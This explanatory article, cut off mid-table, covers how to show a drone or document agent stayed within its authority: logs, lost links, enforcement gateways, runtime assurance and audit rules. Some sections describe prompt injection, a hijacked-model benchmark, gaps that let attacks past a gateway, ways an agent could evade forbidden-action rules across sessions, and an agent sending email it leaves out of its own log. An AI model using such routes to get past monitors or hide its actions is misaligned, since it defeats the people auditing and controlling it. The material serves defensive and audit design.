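# Proving that an autonomous system stayed within its authority, and keeping it safe when communications fail

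## What does it mean for an autonomous system to stay within its authority?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include survey drones, driverless cars and software agents, which are programs that choose their own next action and carry it out through other software. NASA's *HR-39*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, defines autonomy more strictly, as the ability to operate independently of any system on Earth, without communication from mission control. The spacecraft needs this ability so that it can make itself safe if contact fails or the crew cannot act. Most other autonomous systems keep some communication open with a person, and a person or an institution sets limits on what they may do.

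Those limits make up the system's authority boundary, the set of actions, places, times, resources and amounts that a responsible person or body has permitted. A system stays within its authority if it does nothing outside that set. A regulator, an insurer or a court may later want to know whether it did. Since they weren't there, they have to rely on telemetry, the measurements and event records that a system, or equipment around it, produces for others to read, live or later. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines telemetry more narrowly for radio, as the use of telecommunication to automatically indicate or record measurements at a distance from the instrument. The wider definition also includes a mail server's list of deliveries, which contains no measurements but is often better evidence than they are.

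### A drone and a document agent

Suppose a survey company has permission to fly a drone inside a marked area for 40 minutes. The drone's top speed is 20 metres per second, and it takes one position fix (a reading of where it is) every second. A full flight therefore yields about 2,400 fixes.

The second example is a document agent used in an office. A document agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that can call tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "send this email" that other software runs when the model calls them. A company lets its agent read one folder and email one law firm. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a very similar case, with records invented for teaching, to show how an auditor could check what a company claims about its agent.

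In both examples somebody has given permission, but a permission is of little use to an outsider unless it is recorded as a grant that names who may do what, within which limits and until when. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, gives a longer list of what a grant should name, including the resource, the allowed operation, bounds on values, an expiry date, any approval required, and whether the holder may pass the permission on. The drone's grant looks fairly complete against that list, but the agent's does not. "One folder and one law firm" doesn't specify whether the agent may send every file in the folder, still do so next year, or hand the job to another agent.

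The examples also differ in whether the system's actions must pass through a gateway, a component outside the system's control that can block and record them. The agent's email must go through the company's mail server, which is a gateway, but the drone can cross the line without passing through one. The mail server routinely produces an outside record of the agent's emails, while an outside record of the drone's path exists only if someone has arranged for one, for instance with radar.

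### Ability, permission and wisdom

People often run together whether a system was able to do something, whether it had permission, and whether doing it was wise.

Ability is the easiest to establish and the least informative. When the drone is 200 metres inside its boundary, it can be outside in ten seconds. In Zhao's case, the agent has an email tool with no restriction on recipients, so it can write to anybody, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That configuration is a reason for worry, but only a record of the run can show whether the agent wrote to anybody else.

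Eide and Holt (2026) address the opposite confusion, inferring permission from ability, in *ARC*, a proposal for governing robots in workplaces and care homes. They call it a category error. A robot keeps its abilities wherever it goes, but its permission also depends on the place, the people there and the supervision available. Each grant of permission in their proposal therefore covers one identified robot doing one class of task at one site. The same robot may have wide autonomy in a warehouse and much less in a care home. If a care home resident says "Give me my insulin", the robot should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange, however capable it is of handling a syringe. The proposal comes from a company, Wybe Labs, and has not been peer reviewed. The company says the proposal's numerical thresholds are unvalidated, but the distinction between ability and permission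 does not depend on them.

Telling a system its limits also doesn't ensure that it keeps to them. Eide and Holt cite ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark of how well AI models respect physical safety constraints when they control a robot. Every model tested had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to reason about the robot's body, physics and images together. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But an outsider would still need evidence of what the system did, which an instruction in its prompt doesn't provide.

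An action can be within a system's authority and still be unwise. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with valid permission to issue refunds up to a fixed amount. The permission limits what the agent can reach and how much it can pay out, but does not determine whether a particular customer should get a refund today. Similarly, the document agent could stay within its grant and send the law firm a draft that its author had not finished. A drone that swerves out of its permitted area to avoid a helicopter, by contrast, has acted wisely but exceeded its authority, and an accurate record has to show that it left the area. People can decide afterwards whether to hold that against the operator.

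An employee may have the ability and the formal authority to do something, and still hold back because the circumstances are wrong. Human organizations rely on professional judgment, supervision and the fear of consequences for this restraint. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that software agents lack it, and that their permissions should therefore shrink when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. For example, an agent approved for trading in calm markets might be restricted to smaller positions, or to recommendations only, when the market becomes illiquid, even though nobody has modified the agent.

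This turns some questions about whether an action was wise into questions about whether it was permitted, which records can settle, but it cannot do so for all of them. Shajari concedes that encoding a requirement provides no protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it, and places many social and ethical requirements in that group. The supporting tests covered only trading, with a simulated broker.

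*DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether language models can distinguish a lack of permission from other reasons not to act. Each model reads a user's instruction and a proposed action, then chooses whether to act, ask for authorization, request information or refuse. Under the prompt's rules, the model should ask for authorization only when an action is feasible and well specified but needs the user's explicit permission, and it should not refuse merely because permission or information is missing. Separating these responses is sensible because the problems have different remedies. A person can quickly grant missing permission, but missing information has to be found, and neither permission nor information makes an inherently harmful action acceptable.

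Of these questions, telemetry is best suited to the question of permission, because an outsider can compare the grant with a record of events. Whether an action was wise depends on circumstances and intentions that are mostly not logged, so a drone's record may show no violations even if the flight was foolish. According to Zhao, no record can show what an approver understood or intended.

### Why "never" is harder to show than "once"

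NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks. The drone's log is mainly a list of times and positions, and the agent's is a list of files read and emails sent.

Two mathematical tools protect such lists against tampering. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry compares it to a fingerprint, because finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, it protects the data's authenticity (who signed it) and integrity (that nobody has changed it since), but does not keep the data secret. Neither tool can reveal an event that nobody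 recorded, which is an important limit when they are used to support claims of good behaviour.

Write *A* for the marked area and *x(t)* for the drone's position *t* seconds after take-off. The claim that the drone left its area once is

*x(t)* lies outside *A* for **some** *t* between 0 and 2,400.

The claim that it never left is

*x(t)* lies inside *A* for **every** *t* between 0 and 2,400.

Proving that the system left its permitted area only requires showing where it was at one moment. One genuine position fix, taken at second 1,312 and 60 metres outside the boundary, is enough, even if the other 2,399 fixes are missing. Satellite receivers err by a few metres, though, so a fix two metres outside proves little.

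No single fix can prove that the drone never left the area. Even the full set of 2,400 fixes can't prove it alone, because the fixes are almost a second apart and the drone covers 20 metres in a second at top speed. The proof also needs an argument about what the drone could have done between fixes, and assurance that no fixes are missing. If the log has only 2,000 fixes, all inside the area, the drone could have been outside at the times of the missing 400.

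The document agent sends emails one at a time, so its record has no gaps between readings, but emails can still be missing from it. A genuine mail server log entry showing that the agent wrote to a newspaper proves that it exceeded its authority, even if other records are missing. To show that it never did, the company must produce every email the agent sent, along with some reason to believe that the list is complete and that no message left by another route. Under Zhao's audit rules, one authenticated exception contradicts the claim that a system stayed within its authority, while supporting the claim requires evidence covering every action in scope. If the records fit both compliance and violation, the verdict is "undecidable".

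Losing records can therefore easily make it impossible to prove that a system stayed within its authority, although a surviving record of a violation still proves that it did not.

### What a lost link takes away

Records go missing for ordinary reasons, and for a moving machine the most common is probably a radio problem. Degraded connectivity means a link that is slow, intermittent, one-way or jammed, or that has failed completely. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses the term "lost link" when a pilot can no longer control an unmanned aircraft because the control link has failed. Its glossary divides the link into an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which sends back the aircraft's status and gives the pilot situational awareness.

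Suppose the survey drone loses all contact 12 minutes into its flight and regains it three minutes later. During those three minutes, the operator cannot turn the drone around, shorten the flight or order a landing, and the operator's map shows only the drone's last known position. In that time, 180 position fixes fail to arrive, and a drone at that speed has more than enough time to leave its area and come back.

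If only the uplink fails, the operator can't stop the drone from crossing the line, but can still watch it happen, and the evidence survives. If only the downlink fails, the operator can still send commands but can't see their effects. If both fail, the operator can neither correct the drone nor see what it does, so nobody on the ground has a record of the time when the drone was beyond correction.

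The drone itself may hold a record of its flight. ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot program for drones, keeps flight records in two places. According to ArduPilot's *Logs*, the autopilot writes "dataflash" logs on board, often to a memory card, while the ground station (the operator's computer) writes telemetry logs from what it receives over the link. The contents are very similar, with some exceptions, but the two kinds of log differ as evidence in several ways.

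According to ArduPilot's *Telemetry Logs*, a telemetry log records the messages that pass between autopilot and ground station, starting when the operator presses the connect button. Because the log is live, someone can act on it while acting still helps. Once a position fix has reached the ground, no later fault or alteration aboard the drone can change it. But the log has gaps wherever the link dropped out.

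The onboard log can cover the whole outage, but it arrives late. ArduPilot's *Log Download* notes that the autopilot does not respond to requests for its logs until someone disarms the vehicle, which in practice means after landing. If the drone sinks in a lake, the log may never arrive. Until somebody copies it, the only record of those three minutes is on a card inside the machine whose conduct is in question, and the survey company will probably be the first to handle that card.

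An outsider who has both logs should compare them. If the 2,220 fixes outside the outage agree, that is good evidence that the radio and the memory card both worked. It is weaker evidence that the positions were true, because both logs normally draw on the same receiver on the drone, and an error there would appear in both. It is weaker still as evidence about the outage itself, because anyone who wanted to hide a detour would alter only the 180 fixes that nobody else had a copy of.

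The document agent can end up in the same position if the computer it runs on loses its connection to the rest of the company's network. The server that could withdraw its grant and the server that collects its logs are then both out of reach. The agent can't send email, because the mail gateway is on the other side of the break. But if the computer holds its own copy of the folder, along with other files that the agent has no permission to open, the agent can keep reading, and during the outage the only record of what it reads is on that computer.

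## How are the limits written down and enforced?

The document agent that lost its network connection could keep opening files outside its folder because nothing on its computer stopped it. To stop it, someone has to turn the permission into a yes-or-no question that a program can answer about each action, and then place that program where every action must pass through it. An instruction like "You may read the case folder and write to our lawyers" is clear enough for a new employee but not for a program.

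### From a grant to a test

For a vehicle, the question is mostly arithmetic. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on keeping complex control systems safe, write each limit as a function of the vehicle's state (its position, speed and so on) that must never fall below zero. The survey drone needs two such functions:

*g₁* = distance to the boundary in metres, with a minus sign if the drone is outside

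*g₂* = 2,400 minus the seconds since take-off

The drone is within its limits as long as both functions are zero or more. In one of the tutorial's own examples, two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, so the function is their separation in metres minus 30.

Limits on a vehicle can also cover what it does with the data it collects. Vijeev, Ganapathy and Bhattacharyya (2019), in *Regulating Drones in Restricted Spaces*, proposed that the owner of an area send a policy to each visiting drone before it enters. One policy lets the drone navigate by camera but forbids it to store or transmit the pictures. Another lets it transmit them once a filter has blurred faces and number plates. The drone's software labels every picture. Only the filter can change the label from "camera" to "blurred", and the network interface accepts only pictures labelled "blurred".

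A software agent has no position to measure, so its limits are mostly lists. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes an agent's scope as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where

- *R* is the set of resources it may use, such as a folder or an email address;
- *A* is the set of action types it may carry out, such as "read" or "send external email" (the letter has nothing to do with the drone's marked area);
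- *D* is the set of data classes it may handle, such as "internal" or "confidential";
- *X* is the set of combinations of action types that it may not carry out in the same session.

Muruaga uses a separate budget for limits that build up over a session. It sets ceilings on the number of times the job may pass from one agent to another, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combining different domains, computing cost, and "blast radius", a running total of how much damage the agent's actions could do. Each resource has a blast score between 0 and 1. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry gets 0.14 and an external email 0.78, largely because nobody can recall an email. With a ceiling of 2, an agent could send two external emails but not a third.

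Other limits depend on facts that the agent's request doesn't contain. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests permission to release new software. The agent must first collect signed statements from separate services. A rule written in Cedar, a language for access policies, then permits the release only if the tests have passed, they cover at least 80% of the code, two people have approved it, no review comment is open, and the security scan found no critical or high-severity flaws. The same facts always give the same decision, so an outsider can check it later by running the rule again. However, the signatures only show that the services made the statements, not that the statements are true.

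### Delegation and forbidden combinations

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. Muruaga's rule for combining the scope of the agent that delegates with the scope of the role that it delegates to is

*S₁* ⊓ *S₂* = (*R₁* ∩ *R₂*, *A₁* ∩ *A₂*, *D₁* ∩ *D₂*, *X₁* ∪ *X₂*).

When one agent passes work to another, the new agent gets only the permissions that the first agent holds and that its own role also allows. It is subject to every prohibition that applies to either. Suppose the document agent passes work to a summary agent whose role covers the case folder and the company archive. The summary agent gets access only to the case folder, because the document agent had no access to the archive. If the document agent may not combine two types of action, the summary agent may not combine them either.

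The gateway computes the new scope, so neither agent can widen it. Whatever the document agent has already spent also counts against the summary agent's budget. Muruaga proves from these rules that the set of resources an agent can still reach never grows at any step of a delegation chain. An attacker who takes over the summary agent is therefore limited to the resources that agent can still reach. These may be all the resources the document agent could reach, since the theorem allows the set to stay the same.

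Delegation chains can also branch. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits the purchase of one item. The user's agent delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both keep to their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, each agent must reserve the item from a shared count before buying it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, lists limits on what separate actions may add up to ("aggregation bounds") among the field's main unsolved problems.

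Forbidden combinations are the least familiar part of the scope. For example, the company might let its document agent read confidential files and send external email, but not both in one session. Each permission is useful alone, since the agent might summarise a confidential file for a colleague one day and email the law firm for an appointment the next. To enforce this, the gateway keeps a list of the action types used so far in the session.

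1. The agent reads a public price list. The gateway permits this and adds "read public file" to the list.
2. The agent opens a confidential draft. The gateway permits this too and adds "read confidential file".
3. The agent tries to email the law firm. The action type is in *A* and the address is in *R*, so a gateway that judged each request by itself would let the email through. But "read confidential file" and "send external email" together form a pair in *X*, and the gateway refuses.

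The rule is blunt enough to stop the email even if its text is only "See you at ten". It also applies in reverse. If the agent had sent the email first, the gateway would have refused to open the draft, even though an email already sent can't contain anything from the draft.

The company may want the agent to send the confidential draft to its lawyers. Muruaga's design allows whoever starts the session to declare in advance that the task needs both actions, which removes the pair from *X* for that session. The model can't make this declaration. Once the pair is removed, only the other checks, such as the list of permitted recipients, can stop the agent from sending the draft to a stranger.

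An agent could also evade the rule against that pair of actions by copying the draft into a new document and sending it to someone inside the company, because no two of those steps form a forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore also forbids some sequences of three or more action types. This still doesn't stop an agent that reads the file in one session and sends it in the next, because the list of its actions starts empty each session.

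### A gateway that every action must pass

A common reason a model ignores the limits in its prompt is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read. Surapani and colleagues argue that the limits should be checked when the agent calls a tool, because that is when a plan becomes an action that others can see. They rely on complete mediation, an old security principle that every access must be checked, however many earlier ones have passed.

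In Muruaga's design, the model can only propose a tool call, and the gateway decides whether to carry it out. The gateway checks that

- the agent has a verified identity in the delegation chain;
- the action fits the scope, the forbidden combinations and the budget;
- the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy;
- a person has approved this exact action, if its estimated impact is above a threshold;
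- the store that keeps the evidence is available;
- the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

If any check fails, the gateway refuses. Salfeld-Nebgen's design also takes away the agent's credentials for high-risk actions, so the agent can collect the evidence for a release but can't release anything itself.

Muruaga reports an evaluation with 3,154 instances. That figure combines six quite different tests.

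| Test | Instances | What Muruaga did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains | 99 | Ran constructed cases with 2 to 8 steps of delegation | The expected decision in all 99 |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Applied the checks to prepared attack records | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%, direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Applied the checks to a list of attack tools | Disruptive attacks fell from 100% to 0%, stealthy ones from 100% to 30% |
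| AgentDojo, usefulness | 949 | Let a live model work on tasks with and without the gateway | Task completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points |
| AgentDojo, hijacked model | 609 | Inserted the attacker's tool call directly | See below |
| Adaptive attacks | 43 | Designed attacks and legitimate controls with full knowledge of the system | The gateway blocked 23 of 24 attack variants |

The test with the hijacked model is the most informative. It uses AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated work in an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. A model that resists prompt injection would make any gateway look effective, so Muruaga removed the model's judgment from the test. After the model's first legitimate tool call, the test program inserted the attacker's call as though the model had made it.

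Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of exfiltration attempts (sending data or money to somebody who should not have it) succeeded, depending on the domain and the type of attack. With it, none succeeded in any of the four domains. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Four were deletions that got through because nobody had put the pair "read" and "delete" in *X*. In the other 14, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's own task, and 12 of those were calendar entries.

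The results depend heavily on how well the rules are written. When Muruaga removed a single pair from *X* in the InjecAgent test, data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. In Agent Security Bench, two data-export tools got through because they were labeled "write" instead of "send external". Action types also don't cover the details of a call, such as the amount of a payment, so a single harmful action within the scope can pass. This explains most of the direct harm that remained in InjecAgent.

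The gateway also reduced task completion across the 949 pairs of task and attack, by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. With simulated approvals, completion fell by 10 points on banking tasks but did not fall on travel tasks. The checks took under a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases on an idle laptop, excluding network delays.

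Muruaga, an independent researcher working alone, wrote the system, its rules for each benchmark and the adaptive attacks. The benchmarks are synthetic, nobody has checked the proofs by machine, and the threat model assumes that the attacker can't compromise the gateway or the evidence store. Blocking every attack is also less distinctive given the paper's own comparison with Progent, an existing system that checks tool calls against a policy. With hand-written rules, Progent also blocked every attack in the domains available for comparison, and it reduced usefulness by about as much. There is good evidence that a gateway with carefully written rules can stop known kinds of exfiltration even when the model is fully compromised. There is much weaker evidence on whether forbidden combinations are the best way to write those rules, or on how the system would fare against an attacker who adapts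 over many steps.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Whether a better monitor could have told the attacker's calendar entries from the user's depends partly on what a monitor can observe. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what any monitor can achieve if it follows a program step by step and stops it just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has access only to the steps of the current run so far, not to future steps or to what the program would have done in other circumstances.

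It can therefore enforce only policies that meet three conditions. Whether a run complies must not depend on other runs. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. And a later step must not be able to repair a violation, because the program could end before the repair. Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and they have the form "this bad thing never happens".

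Schneider's example, which is very close to the document agent's case, is a two-state monitor that enforces "no send after a file read". The monitor starts in a state that permits everything, and the first file read moves it to a state that permits everything except sending. Unlike Muruaga's pair, this rule lets the agent send first and read afterwards.

"Never email anyone but the law firm" and "never send more than three emails" are also safety properties. "Answer every letter" is not, because an unanswered letter may still be answered later, and stopping the agent wouldn't produce an answer.

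Information leaks are hard for a monitor to detect because it has only one run of the system to check. An email reveals something about the confidential draft if its text would have been different had the draft been different, and testing that requires comparing runs. As Schneider points out, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead, which is why "no send after a file read" also stops harmless emails.

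Schneider doesn't discuss intent, but the same argument applies to it. A calendar entry with the same title and time is acceptable if the user wanted it and a violation if it came from text planted by an attacker. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor would need to determine whether the agent would have made the entry without the planted text, and that run never took place. Muruaga's check against the declared task, another substitute, compares the action with a list of resources and action types written beforehand, so a false calendar entry passes whenever the real task involves calendar entries.

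Better records can make some of these rules testable. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a system that tracks where each value in a tool call came from. A gateway can use that record to enforce a rule such as "the recipient's address must come from the user". A company could also have another language model judge whether an email reveals too much. The gateway would then reliably enforce that model's judgment, but the judgment could be wrong.

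Even some safety properties are unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing logins, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because it can't stop the deadline from passing. The drone's 40-minute limit has the same problem. If the drone is still in the air in the last second, stopping its software won't land it in time.

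### Taking over a vehicle before it reaches the line

A gateway can block an email, but a drone that is five metres from its boundary and flying towards it at 20 metres per second will cross it whatever its software does next. The monitor therefore has to act earlier and enforce the stricter rule that the drone must always have enough room to stop before the boundary.

Hobbs and colleagues express this as a difference between two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the vehicle is within its limits now. The safe set contains only the states from which the vehicle can stay within its limits from now on. A car moving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, so it is in the constraint set, but not in the safe set, because it can't stop in time.

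Suppose the survey drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared. From a speed of *v* it needs *v*²/8 metres to stop, which is 50 metres at top speed and about 3 metres at 5 metres per second. If it is flying straight at the boundary, it is in the safe set as long as it is at least *v*²/8 metres away.

Engineers call the usual design for enforcing such a rule the simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that does the job well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a paper that the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, a 2022 paper on such safety filters, gives the switching rule in one line:

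command sent to the motors = the complex controller's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup controller's command.

Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the drone is 51 metres from the line at full speed. Another tenth of a second would bring it to 49 metres, which is too close to stop before the line. The monitor therefore passes control to the backup, which brakes and stops the drone a metre short of the line.

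In May 2016, this approach worked with a human as the complex controller. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted to him over the radio for the third time, an automatic ground collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need to determine why the pilot had stopped flying. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a main strength of the design, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. The survey company could therefore replace its drone's neural network without verifying the monitor again.

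The proof depends on the model of the vehicle. If a tailwind or worn brakes increase the stopping distance to 60 metres, a monitor that assumes 50 will act too late. Engineers can add a margin, but then the backup takes over more often and the drone can fly at speed in less of its area. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that is meant to reduce these drawbacks. It works out the safe region during operation, to suit the current conditions, and switches between several backup controllers. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults.

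Most of this work concerns collisions and similar dangers, but the same design can enforce limits on authority. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to a car's high-level commands, checking whether each one would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. Limits on authority can conflict with safety. A monitor that strictly enforced the boundary would stop the drone from swerving out of its area to avoid a helicopter, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

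### What enforcement leaves to be shown

An outsider who knows that the company used a gateway or a boundary monitor still needs to check whether it enforced the right limits. If the drone's monitor has last year's map, it will keep the drone inside the wrong area and report no violations. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the Cedar rules guarantee only enforcement of the policy as written, which may not be the policy the organisation needed.

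A correct policy can also lose its limits before it reaches the component that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues the agent a credential that reads "may send mail", with no limit on content or recipient. The mail server would accept this credential and deliver the summary to Bob as well. Zhou and Zhang's test is that the installed controls must allow only what the approved policy permits. To apply it, an outsider needs the grant, the settings that were in force, and evidence of when each version was loaded.

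Vijeev and colleagues propose that a visiting drone supply some of that evidence itself. Before the drone enters an area, protected hardware on board sends the area's owner a signed summary of the installed software. The hardware then stops the drone's other programs from changing the owner's policy. The owner can tell from the summary that the right software is installed, but not that every action goes through it. They note that in their prototype, two programs on the drone could avoid the checks by connecting directly to each other.

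Schneider warns of the same gap. The rule "no send after a file read" works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and some ways may be hidden deep in the system. The document agent's mail server may show that every email went to the law firm. But if the agent also has a web browser, it can paste the draft into a form on a public website, and the mail server won't record it.

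Muruaga describes the gateway's audit trail as complete, because the gateway must store a record before it carries out an action. But the trail is complete only for actions that reach the gateway. If another route was open, the verdict is undecidable even when the gateway log contains no violations. The company can strengthen its case by blocking every network connection from the agent's computer except the one to the gateway, and by letting the outsider inspect that configuration. Records kept by others, such as the law firm's own mail log, help to check the gateway's record of the emails.

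The drone's monitor depends on the position receiver. If the receiver is wrong by 100 metres, the monitor will keep the drone inside an area shifted 100 metres from the permitted one, and its log will show no violations.

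## Which records show that the system stayed within its limits?

Suppose the company with the document agent tells a client that "a person approves every external email", and the client sends an auditor to check. The auditor doesn't yet know what to look for in the mail gateway's log, because the company hasn't specified which months the claim covers, whether one approval can cover ten emails, or whether clicking "OK" in a chat window counts as approval.

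### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, and the version of it that applied;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

All four must be settled before anyone reads the records. Otherwise the company could look through its logs and then choose a month without violations, or a definition of "approve" that its emails happen to meet. Zhao adapts the idea from professional assurance work, where a practitioner accepts an engagement only after checking that the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

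Zhao rewrites the company's sentence to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the email's recipient and the hash of its attachment before the email is sent. Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server (the program that issues grants) logs each grant, and the mail gateway logs each delivery.

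The new claim is narrower than the one the client heard. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, such as a message with a secret typed into the body, and it allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The client may want more than that, but can now tell what to ask for.

Zhao's decision rule has three possible verdicts.

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
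- The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action within its scope, and each of those actions conforms.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Same records, same verdict

Zhao proves a short lemma that explains why a verdict of "supported" is so much harder to reach than one of "contradicted". Here, a "world" is one possible history of the period, together with the records it left. A decision rule is "sound" if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true.

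**Lemma.** If two worlds contain the same records but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both.

**Proof.** The rule uses only the records, so it gives the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

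For example, suppose the agent's log lists emails *a* and *b*, both sent with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent email *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only this log can't tell which happened. The auditor could tell from the gateway's log, because *c* appears there only if the agent sent it.

Zhao assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its records but never invents them. Zhao also assumes that independent writers, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. The assumption about the audited party is generous, but dropping it would only add possible worlds, so any claim that the records can't support under it would remain unsupported.

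Three conditions for support follow from the lemma, each by constructing a second world.

To support the claim that an agent stayed within its limits, the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. Suppose the agent could have sent one more email without a grant and left every independent record unchanged. The records would then be the same whether or not it sent the email, so no sound rule could return "supported". The usual source of the necessary evidence is a log that the audited party doesn't write, kept at a point that every relevant action must pass through. Auditors of company accounts work in the same way when they start from a third party's confirmation and look for the matching entry in the books.

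**Approval tied to the action's exact arguments.** An action's arguments are the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. Suppose the authorization server recorded only that a user, Alvarez, approved "an email" at 10:02. That entry would be the same whether Alvarez approved the email that the agent sent or one to somebody else. An approval that appears only in the agent's own records is inadequate for a similar reason. The condition doesn't require separate approval for each email. Zhao prefers grants for a defined batch, because people who must confirm each action may stop reading what they confirm.

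Signatures and hash chains (which tie each log entry to the one before it) protect only the entries that the agent has made. If the agent sends an email without logging it, those entries don't change, so the incomplete log still passes verification.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The company could meet all of them for email and still be unable to support a claim about everything the agent sends out, because the agent can also use other routes, such as the web browser.

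### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao applies the method to the March claim in five situations. The records are invented, so the case shows how the reasoning works but not how often each problem occurs in practice.

In the first situation, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. The auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration contains no emails.

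In the second, the auditor has all three logs for an email labelled tx-19. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that Alvarez had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment hash. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14. The gateway computed the attachment's hash itself and logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash as the grant. This email met the policy, but to support the whole claim, the auditor still has to match every other March delivery to a grant in the same way.

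In the third situation, the agent sent tx-23 to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat interface but no reference to a grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it, so the records contradict the March claim.

That verdict means only that there was no grant, which P-7 requires. Alvarez may still have read the email carefully and wanted it sent. Zhao also cites a draft standard under which a confirmation in an agent's interface isn't authorization by itself. The draft developed from *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), a proposal for applying existing internet standards to agents.

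In the fourth situation, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant, and the company lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The email may have had a grant that no surviving record shows, so its status is undecidable, and the auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record keeping.

In the last situation, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email has no grant, but it violates the policy only if the agent sent it. Its status is undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as one showing which program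 connected to the gateway.

### What each record should contain

Two of the five situations depend on a field that nobody recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao extends, proves that if a policy depends on a certain field, and that field is missing from every entry that could bear on the policy, compliance is undecidable however many events the log contains. Its example is a log that shows an agent called a database but leaves out the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action from it.

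Most of the fields below appear in Zhao's sample records. The delegation chain and the record of earlier attempts come from Nian and colleagues.

| Field | In the email case | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Links the entries in different logs that concern the same email |
| Agent and version | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | Shows which agent acted, and whether it was the one the company had documented |
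| User | Alvarez | Shows on whose behalf the agent acted |
| Delegation chain | The user, the agent and any agent it passed work to | Shows who started the task, when the last agent in the chain is the only one visible |
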